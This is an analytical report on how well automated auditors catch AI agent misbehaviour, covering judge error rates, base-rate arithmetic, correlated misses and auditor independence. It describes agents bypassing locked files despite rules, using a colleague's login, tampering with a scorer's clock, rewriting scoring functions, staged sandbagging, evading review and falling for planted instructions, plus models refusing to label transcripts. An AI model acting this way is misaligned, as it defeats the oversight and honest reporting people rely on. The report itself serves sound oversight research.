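*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, from November 2026, uses 100 public recordings of people working with a coding agent instead of invented scenes. A language model chose a natural place to cut each recording. The auditor then took over as the user and supplied the tool results, while the model under test took over as the agent, for at most three exchanges. Judges read the whole transcript but scored only what happened after the cut.

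The auditor steered each session towards one of three situations. In the first, the user only asks questions and never requests a change. In the second, the agent's login fails and a nearby file contains a colleague's login. In the third, the agent needs to edit a locked file. Three models faced all three situations in all 100 sessions, for a total of 900 audits.

To measure realism, a judge compared each transcript with a real session and picked the more realistic of the two. The untouched sessions from which the audits started won only 43% of their comparisons, so the appropriate target for an audit is 43% rather than 50%. The continuations won 42%, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4.0 points below the originals to 1.5 points above. Petri won 29% when it built the same three situations from scratch.

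A real agent had misbehaved in some of the comparison sessions, so the judge could not identify an audit by misbehaviour alone. But the measurement covers continuations of only ten sessions, and much of what the judge read in each was the genuine first part. The method is meant to have the audited model read that part too, but the temptation to misbehave comes in the invented part.

In 5 of the 900 audits, the model's output seemed to express doubt about whether the situation was real. One of these five outputs raised the possibility that the locked file was a "test/sandbox mechanism". None of the 900 audits contained an assertion by the model that it was being evaluated. One of the 100 untouched sessions contained a similar doubt about whether the situation was real.

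This is far below AISI's 96%, but the two studies used different models and situations, and the researchers did not audit any Claude model. They also counted only suspicions that a model put into words. That count may become less informative as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

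The situation affected the results much more than the choice of model did. The models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of every 100 sessions, but used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6. A locked file might be a mistake in the settings, so the researchers repeated that situation with a written rule against editing such files. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the lock. Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions, and in one it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way past it.

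One person judged 30 of the same cases without seeing the judges' verdicts, and could decide 28. The person agreed with every verdict on the login and the locked file, and with 7 of 10 on the questions. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documents, which counted as a violation under the judge's instructions but not in the person's view. The error was arguably the person's, but that judge's violation rate would be too high for a buyer who cares only about changes to working code.

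The method has other weaknesses. The auditor and the judges come from the same model family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which may have affected that model's scores. All the sessions began with a Claude model's work, and a different model might notice that it did not write the first part. The auditor also did not always create the temptation. In some of the login audits, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login, so the judge recorded no violation even though the agent had not been tested.

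## Error rates of machine judgements and what they mean at scale

Most audits of an agent's behaviour now end with a language model judging from a transcript whether the agent did something wrong. To measure how often these judgements are right, researchers need transcripts that people have already labelled.

### METR's labelled transcripts

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, published such a collection in October 2025, called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. Staff and contractors read 2,690 of the runs and found that 1,014 were benign and 1,676 contained some behaviour of interest. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are benign, but expects to be wrong about 6% of them.

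METR focused on two behaviours. In *reward hacking*, an agent gets a high score by cheating the scorer or ignoring the task's rules. In *sandbagging*, it hides its ability by performing worse than it could.

The reward hacking in MALT comes from 103 runs in which agents cheated without being told to. METR found these runs mostly by following up odd scores and searching for words like "hack" and "exploit".

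METR staged most of the sandbagging because it found no natural examples of the more serious kinds. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or refuse them on a pretext, without getting caught in its code or output. The model's reasoning often mentioned these instructions, which would have given the answer away, so METR had another model edit out the mentions. In one run, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task", which still makes the sabotage very obvious. A model with its own reasons to hide its ability might not write them down, and METR advises against relying on transcripts to catch sandbagging.

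METR then asked several models to score each run from 0 to 10. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a run catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. METR estimated that its researchers could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

Some of the misses were glaring. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program tampered with the scorer's clock, so that the program always appeared to take a thousandth of its real time. A monitor using OpenAI's o4-mini scored this run 0, with the explanation that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

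### The 2026 rerun

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's test a year later with two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three others, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

All five models recognised a run in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the scoring function so every submission would pass, but they missed some harder cases. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, puts GPT-5's recall on reward hacking at 98% and sandbagging detection at 71% to 81%.

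GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, so newer models can't explain why the best result on reward hacking rose from 87% to 98%. The two tests may have used different runs, since METR released only 7,179 runs publicly, or the 98% may refer to a different threshold. With about 100 real cases, chance also matters. If METR tested its monitors on all 103 cases, the 95% interval for its 87% result is about 80% to 92%.

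Two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An automated audit needs a rule for refusals, because a program that counts only flags will treat an unlabelled transcript as clean.

Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky actions that agents had taken for real users. They concluded from the whole study that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They don't consider the auditors feasible for work that requires catching nearly every case, but find them extremely useful for estimating how common a problem is. The arithmetic below supports their view on catching nearly every case, but adds a major condition to their view on estimating how common a problem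 is.

### Judging from a screenshot

A *computer-use agent* operates ordinary programs by clicking and typing. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) asked five models that can read images whether such agents had completed their tasks. Each model saw only the instruction and a screenshot of the final screen. They took the benchmarks' own automatic verdicts as the truth, so no person checked the answers.

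| | macOS tasks | Windows tasks | Linux tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| Accuracy of three small open models | 82% to 87% | 66% to 69% | 68% to 73% |
| Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude (kappa) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

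It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. If each judge answers "done" half the time, they will agree on 50% of tasks by chance, and a kappa of 0.66 means that they actually agree on 83%. The two best models would then contradict each other on about one Windows task in six. (They would still agree more often than two judges of this accuracy whose mistakes were unrelated, so many of their mistakes must be the same ones.)

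All five models were old by the time the study appeared, and current ones would probably do better. But part of the problem is incomplete evidence. A screenshot of a settings page may not show whether the agent saved the change, and a better judge couldn't tell from that screenshot either. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement between judges as a sign that they need more evidence.

The study also measured calibration, meaning whether a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.091 on the Windows tasks, which is suspiciously good. If a judge answers "done" whenever its confidence exceeds 50%, the squared gap for each wrong answer is at least 0.25, so a judge that is wrong 29% of the time can't score below about 0.073. To score 0.091, GPT-4o must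 have been close to undecided nearly every time it was wrong. METR found that its monitors, by contrast, rarely gave a score between the two extremes.

### Ten thousand transcripts

A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low. Suppose that an auditor with this rate and a recall of 80% reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% are bad:

| | Auditor flags it | Auditor passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
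| Good | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The auditor flags 575 transcripts, 80 of them correctly, for a precision of 14%. It misses 20 bad transcripts. Most of the flags are wrong because there are 99 times as many good transcripts as bad ones, so wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones produces more flags than correctly flagging 80% of the bad ones.

Precision therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the auditor. The same auditor would perform like this elsewhere:

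| Share of transcripts that are bad | Correct flags per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

Test collections often contain a large share of bad cases, because researchers need enough of them to measure recall. If bad cases are much rarer in a buyer's own company, an auditor whose flags were 94% correct in such a test could be wrong in most of the flags it raises there. METR warns that the share of bad runs in MALT is not a useful guide to how common they are elsewhere.

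In its summary of Hall and Thompson's study, OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. The auditor in the example would produce that ratio if 4% of the transcripts were bad.

A lower false-positive rate can be worth some loss of recall. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), one model auditor caught 81.5% of unsafe runs and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Another version used rules to decide when to call the model, with the rules and prompt tuned together. It caught 72.8% of unsafe runs and flagged 5.9% of safe ones, using less than a third of the tokens. If 1% of runs were unsafe, precision would be about 6.5% for the first version and 11% for the second. Someone still has to decide whether halving the false alarms is worth missing about nine more of every 100 unsafe runs.

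### Estimating how common a problem is

An auditor whose individual flags are mostly wrong can still help estimate the share of bad transcripts. Call this share *p*, the recall *R* and the false-positive rate *F*. Flags come from bad transcripts at rate *R* and from good ones at rate *F*, so

flag rate = *Rp* + *F*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flag rate − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

In the example, the flag rate is 5.75%, so the corrected estimate is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 1%, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. The correction works only if *R* is larger than *F*, an assumption *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains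 that when *R* and *F* are close, the auditor barely distinguishes good from bad and the estimate becomes unstable.

Even when *R* is far above *F*, a small error in the assumed *F* can distort the estimate if the problem is rare. Suppose the auditor's true false-positive rate on these transcripts is 4%, but the formula uses 5%. The auditor raises 80 + 396 = 476 flags, so the flag rate is 4.76% and the formula gives (4.76 − 5) / 75, or −0.3%. A share cannot be negative, but *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate is negative whenever the flag rate falls below the assumed false-positive rate.

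A negative result at least reveals that something is wrong. An error in the other direction produces a believable number:

| True false-positive rate (assumed: 5%) | Estimate when 1% are bad | Estimate when 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | −0.3% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 6% | 2.3% | 11.2% |

Hall and Thompson's optimism about estimating the prevalence of bad behaviour therefore seems right for common problems, but estimates for rare ones require a very precise false-positive rate. MALT has 1,014 human-checked good transcripts. If an auditor flags 5% of them, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%. If the auditor then flags 5.75% of the transcripts in an audit, the estimated prevalence could be anywhere from below zero to about 2.6%. Getting the estimate within a quarter of a percentage point of the true 1% would take about 50,000 human-checked good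 transcripts.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty in the result. The researchers used a model to judge how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. In tests, the model identified 61 of 70 known cases of similar points (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others (its false-positive rate). The researchers then recalculated the corrected estimate 10,000 times, randomly varying these rates and the selection of papers, and took the interval from the spread of the results.

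In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) at Transluce, an AI research lab, used a model judge to look for misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions. The judge flagged severe cases of agents evading review in 1.9% of sessions in a public collection. If it caught 80% of real cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 2.4%. If it caught the same share but wrongly flagged just 1% of innocent sessions, the true rate would be 1.1%. Zhang's team worked mainly on removing false alarms from the severe cases, so misses may well be the larger error. But without measured error rates, the 1.9% figure is only a rough guide to how often agents evade review.

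### What a clean result supports

Auditors often hope to find nothing. Suppose that one with a recall of 80% goes through 3,000 tests without a single finding. If the agent misbehaves in a share *p* of such situations, each test has a chance of 0.8*p* of producing a finding, and the chance of no findings at all is

(1 − 0.8*p*)^3000

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 0.125%, or one case in 800. For *n* tests, a good approximation is

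upper bound ≈ 3 / (*n* × recall)

A clean result in 3,000 tests does not show that the leak rate is zero. If one conversation in 800 led to a leak, the online shop's agent would leak data about 25 times in a month of 20,000 conversations.

Even this bound holds only if the tests are independent and representative. If someone writes 3,000 tests by rewording 30 scenarios a hundred times each, and the wording never affects what the agent does, there are really only 30 tests and the bound rises to roughly 10%. Real records also come in clusters. In Zhang's public collection, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of agents evading review, so an auditor who happened to leave out that user would have reported a much lower rate. If the model behaves better because it suspects a test, the bound applies only to its behaviour under test.

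The auditor also has to know the judge's recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that model judges had a recall of about 20% on agents that handle transactions in real use. With that recall, the bound after 3,000 clean tests is 0.5% instead of 0.125%. The judge flagged nothing in one batch of conversations, and the paper concludes that nobody could put an upper bound on the true rate from that result without independent human data. If the recall is unknown, it may be close to zero for the problem in question, which would make the bound useless.

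An auditor with a 5% false-positive rate will flag about 150 of 3,000 tests even if the agent never misbehaves. A result of "no findings" then means that people reviewed about 150 flags and rejected them all. If these reviewers recognise 90% of the real problems they see, the overall recall is 72%, and the bound rises to about 0.14%.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these calculations use a recall and a false-positive rate that somebody measured against human labels, and people make mistakes too.

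Some labelling mistakes make an auditor look worse than it is. If 6% of METR's 8,229 unread runs are bad, a perfect auditor would flag about 494 runs that are labelled benign. Anyone who trusted the labels would calculate its false-positive rate as 6%. METR avoids this by reporting its results only on the runs that people reviewed.

The opposite mistake is harder to detect. Suppose 100 runs contain reward hacking and people recognise only the 80 obvious ones. An auditor flags 76 of those 80 and 4 of the 20 subtle ones, but those 4 are counted as false alarms because people missed them. Its measured recall is 76/80, or 95%, while its real recall is 80/100, or 80%.

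METR staff found cases by looking for odd scores and telltale words, so a run with an ordinary score and no suspicious words was less likely to enter the collection as a bad case. "Nearly all reward hacking" in Hall and Thompson's results therefore means nearly all of the reward hacking that people had already found. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes the same objection to this result, which tells outsiders little if the employees catch only obvious cases.

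### When repeated runs disagree

If a language model gives the same transcript different verdicts on different readings, the remedy depends on whether its errors are random or systematic.

Suppose the auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate reads each of the 10,000 transcripts twice, and its errors are entirely random. If either reading is enough for a flag, recall rises to 96%, but the false-positive rate nearly doubles to 9.75% and precision falls to 9%. If both readings must flag a transcript, recall drops to 64% and the false-positive rate to 0.25%, which raises precision to 72%.

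If the errors are entirely systematic, the auditor misses the same 20 bad transcripts and flags the same 495 good ones every time, so a second reading wastes money. Real auditors' errors are partly systematic and partly random. A buyer can roughly estimate the mix by having a few hundred transcripts judged several times, which costs little and requires no human labels. Using a second model for the repeat reading helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

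Zhang's judge had to mark a case as a "tough call" if repeated readings would probably split about evenly. The mark is useful for sorting cases, but it is the model's own estimate of its consistency. Running the judge again on the same case checks that estimate directly.

### New data and unfamiliar tricks

An auditor's error rates can change with the transcripts, and they also differ between models. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 5,021 responses from six collections of reward hacking, using the same prompt and threshold throughout. The false-positive rate ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano, so a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another.

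Two of the collections, MALT and TRACE, consist of long runs in which agents use tools. The four strongest judges tested on all six collections were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the rest, and their recall was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. The collections also differed in tasks, lengths and labelling methods, so Quan and colleagues don't attribute the drop to tool use alone. Whatever the cause, the drop matters for auditing agents because an error rate measured on short answers may greatly understate the rate on long transcripts.

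The choice of benign runs in a test matters as much as the choice of misbehaving ones. METR compared misbehaving runs with entirely benign ones, but in ordinary work many agents fail without cheating. For *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which cheating and honest failure can look alike. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by deleting unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. It could also get a high score by doing the work badly in good faith.

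Kezendirane did not need people to label the runs. Software replayed each one, undid the suspected manipulation, and checked whether the score fell. The results below cover 14 runs with attempted cheating and 35 honest failures:

| Auditor | Cheating caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, strict list of what counts as cheating | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cheating defined by its effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
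| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cheating defined by its effect | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the small model's prompt only traded misses for false alarms. The more capable model did better, but its recall of 9 out of 14 comes from a small sample, and the 95% interval runs from 39% to 84%. The fixed rules did best, as expected on the two tricks they were written for.

Kezendirane then scripted runs in which the agent raised its score by adding extra orders to the list and completing them, a trick that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. Gemini flagged none of 5 such runs, and none of 25 more in a repeat. It usually described the agent's actions correctly but did not classify them as manipulation. An auditor can evidently read a transcript well and still apply the criteria badly, and recall measured on familiar tricks does not reveal this problem.

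The prevalence correction has the same weakness, since it applies error rates measured on one set of transcripts to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured its judge's error rates on pairs that involved AI reviewers and also used them for pairs of human reviewers, an assumption the paper calls plausible but untested. An agent's operator can test whether the rates carry over to her own transcripts by having people label a random sample of them, and can repeat the test whenever the agent or the auditor changes.

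### What people can repair by reviewing flags

The usual answer to false alarms is to have a person check every flag. In the example above, the reviewer reads 575 of the 10,000 transcripts. At 15 minutes each, which is fast for a long agent run, this takes about 144 hours. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, 80 confirmed cases remain and precision rises from 14% to 100%.

Her work also gives a much better estimate of how common the problem is. She can divide the 80 confirmed cases by the recall of 80% to get 100 bad transcripts, or 1%. This calculation doesn't use the false-positive rate, which caused the negative estimates. The recall still matters, but less. If it were 70%, the true share would be 1.14%, which is a tolerable error.

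Reviewing flags can't find the 20 bad transcripts that the auditor passed. Finding those requires reading a random sample of the 9,425 passes. Only about one in 470 is bad, so a reviewer would need to read around 1,300 to have a 95% chance of finding even one, which is more than twice the work of checking all the flags. For rare problems, planting known cases among the real transcripts takes less work. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of planted attacks that the monitor sends to human review, and the share of those that the reviewers then escalate. But the results apply only to attacks like the planted ones.

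A person who reads flagged transcripts one at a time will also miss problems spread across several. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some failures become visible only when somebody analyses many runs together. For example, an agent might send one harmless-looking fragment of a secret file in each of 20 conversations.

Reviewers can also reject correct flags. In the repeat of Kezendirane's test with the unfamiliar trick, the small Llama model flagged all 25 cheating runs when it had the full record, and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations described things the agent had not done. A careful reviewer who checked an explanation against the transcript would find it false and might well dismiss the flag. She would have to investigate the run afresh to discover that the agent had cheated, and she may be unwilling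 to do that after several hundred false alarms.

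## When the auditor and the audited system make the same mistakes

Suppose the shop's automated auditor passes a conversation in which the agent leaked an address, and the shop asks a second model to check. If both models learned from much the same text, they may miss the same kinds of problem, including this leak. They may also read the same transcript, from which the harness has dropped a tool result. A problem that two reviewers overlook for a shared reason is a *common-cause miss*.

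An auditor and the agent it audits can also make the same mistake for the same reason. If the agent gave out the address because a caller told a plausible story, an auditor built on the same model may find the story plausible too.

### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models are wrong about the same things. Nine models from seven families (each one developer's line of models) judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

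Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected with independent errors.

Kohli then calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong together. The average was 0.391. For *n* reviewers with an average correlation *r*, the effective number of independent reviewers is

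effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of judges here is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. It approaches 1/*r* as the panel grows, so even a hundred more judges like these would not raise it above 2.6.

The judges' agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it looked. They agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If the nine judges had made errors independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

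Ambiguous sentences explain little of this, since the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94. On a different task, where the judges picked the better of two answers, it was 1.99. But none of these tasks is an audit, and the correlation could be higher or lower when models read long agent transcripts.

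A panel can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping data. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it did better than any of its members.

The effective number also gives little information about the cases that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%. Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole panel fails together.

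### What a second reviewer adds

For two reviewers who each miss a share *p* of the problems, with a correlation *r* between their misses, the share that both miss is

both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If each misses 10%, the result depends heavily on *r*:

| Correlation | Both miss | Of 10 problems the first reviewer missed, the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9 |
| 0.44 | 5% | 5 |
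| 1 | 10% | 0 |

The middle value is the correlation at which nine judges have exactly two effective votes. At the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured, both reviewers would miss 4.5% of leaks, whereas anyone who assumed their errors were independent would expect both to miss 1%.

### Models that favour text like their own

An auditor may also judge an agent too leniently because the agent writes the way the auditor does. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models rated their own text above other text that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more.

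Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a judge from favoring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, the bias shrank by about 8%.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by holding the source of the answers fixed and changing the judge. It tested four model families, and no judge scored its own answers. A simpler comparison had suggested that Qwen judges favoured Qwen answers by 16 percentage points and that Yi judges did not favour Yi answers. Most of that difference arose because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. With the source held fixed,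 judges from all four families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this familiarity reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

The bias also extends beyond model families. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a newer auditor may make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them with the system it audits.

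A different bias appears when a model reviews its work in the same conversation in which it did the work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, showed ten models the same actions both as the model's own earlier turn and as material from a user in a new conversation. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's planted instructions. Telling the model that it had written the code did not have this effect. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, so tests that use prepared examples can make a self-monitoring agent look more reliable than it is.

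Starting a fresh conversation takes little effort and can make a second copy of the same model a useful check. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a lead analyst who declared a comparison group clean after reading only part of the record. A separate copy of Claude Fable 5 read all of it and found the problem. But according to the paper, audits within one model family "share priors" and may miss the same kinds of violation.

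### Twenty-seven programs and the same hard cases

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run two or more programs, written separately to do the same job, and compare their outputs. The Airbus A310 used such a pair to control its slats and flaps. The method works well only if the programs fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. In 1984 Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million test cases.

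Each program handled more than 99% of the cases correctly, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of these cases eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 joint failures.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The shared faults in the researchers' preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

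Shared components may not explain every shared miss, since two auditors with different models, tools and data could still both miss the subtlest leaks. Knight and Leveson studied one small program and concluded that separate versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Accounting rules on independence are mostly about people and money, and an auditor is either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading three kinds of independence from 0 to 3:

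| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the AI provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that fabricates records before committing them to a log |
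| 3 | Someone whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI component, and the auditor has its own route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a developer does not disclose which models and tools it uses, the middle grade can't exceed 1. A named person signs the opinion regardless of the grades.

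Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the scheme with an agent that checks a company's purchases. It compares orders, invoices and delivery records and flags any mismatches. They consider three ways to audit the agent.

In audit A, the agent writes a monthly report on its own checks. The grades are 0, 0 and 0. In audit B, the company's internal audit team runs a second agent that uses the same model family and tools, and relies on the provider's logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1. In audit C, an outside firm uses another vendor's model and does the matching with a fixed program. Secure hardware and signed logs protect the records. The grades are 2, 3 and 3.

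| Fault | Audit A | Audit B | Audit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's note contains hidden instructions that stop the agent from raising a flag | Missed | The second agent may fall for the same note | A good chance of detection |
| An invoice is a duplicate with a different payee | Caught only if the agent notices | The second agent may make the same mistake | The matching program catches it |
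| An employee rewrites the log of flagged purchases | Undetectable | Undetectable | The signed log reveals it |
| The auditing agent secretly cooperates with the audited one | There is no second agent | Undetectable | The two agents share no vendor or tools through which to cooperate |

Audit B gets an overall grade of 0, the same as the agent's report on itself, even though the company has assigned a real team to the job. Audit C gets a 2.

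### Where the 5.9% comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that audit B would find and report 5.9% of the hidden-instruction and duplicate-invoice faults that the purchasing agent had missed, and none of the other two kinds. These figures follow from assumed parameters, not measurements.

The calculation assumes that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause common to both agents. The second agent then catches 9.9% of what the first one missed. The internal team is assumed to report 60% of what its agent catches, which reduces the figure to 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%). Other values that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider plausible give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros for the other two faults come from a separate assumption that ordinary provider logs contain no usable trace of them.

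The 90% looks high because it implies a correlation of 0.89 between the two agents' misses. Kohli measured about 0.44 for models of the same family, and *SynthAVE* measured 0.53. With those correlations, audit B would find and report roughly 25% to 30% of the first two kinds of fault. The comparison is loose, because both measurements come from labelling tasks and because an auditor that runs on the agent's exact model and tools probably shares more of its misses than another model of the same family does. Still, even the top of the published range may be too pessimistic.

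The calculation also leaves out anything human auditors find themselves, so it can't show that internal audit teams find only 5.9% of faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting their figures as expected detection rates for a real system.

### Is the lowest grade a fair summary?

The argument for using the lowest grade as the overall grade is that an attacker needs only one weakness. An auditor under the company's control can approve anything, an auditor with the agent's blind spots misses what the agent missed, and altered records can support any account of events. With an average, a regulator's auditor who relied on the agent's own account could still get a decent grade.

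Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on all 64 combinations of grades, comparing each overall grade with the detection rate for the fault the audit was worst at finding. On a common scale, the average was too high in 92% of combinations and the lowest grade was too high in 27%. So averaging seems clearly worse, at least within their model.

Taking the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade can rank a better audit below a worse one. An internal team with a different model and well-protected evidence (1, 3, 3) gets an overall grade of 1, but its modelled detection rate is at least 51.6% for every kind of fault. An audit graded 2 on all three counts gets an overall grade of 2 with a worst-case detection rate of 45.8%. Among audits with an overall grade of 1, the worst-case rate runs from zero to 51.6%. Multiplying the three grades predicted detection slightly better than taking the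 lowest, though it more often gave an audit too little credit.

These reversals happen because the three scales have no common unit. A 1 for control may reduce detection far less than a 1 for evidence. Splitting one level of a single scale in two would change some audits' overall grades even though their quality stayed the same. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and require auditors to publish all three grades. That seems right, since a buyer can tell from a low grade where to look but needs all three grades to choose between two audits.

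The model also leaves out false alarms. The evidence grade reflects only who could have changed a record, so the auditor must separately declare what each record covers.

Knight and Leveson's objection applies here too. The model treats reviewers with no shared components as missing faults independently, which Ghanem and Al-Bander call an assumption rather than a fact about reviewers. They also show that different causes can produce the same correlation. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.44, every reviewer of this kind may miss the same 4.6% of faults, so adding reviewers would barely help. Alternatively, faults may vary smoothly in difficulty, in which case adding reviewers would help considerably, and nine together would miss only 0.9%. Tests with only two reviewers cannot distinguish these cases.

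### Comparing the remedies

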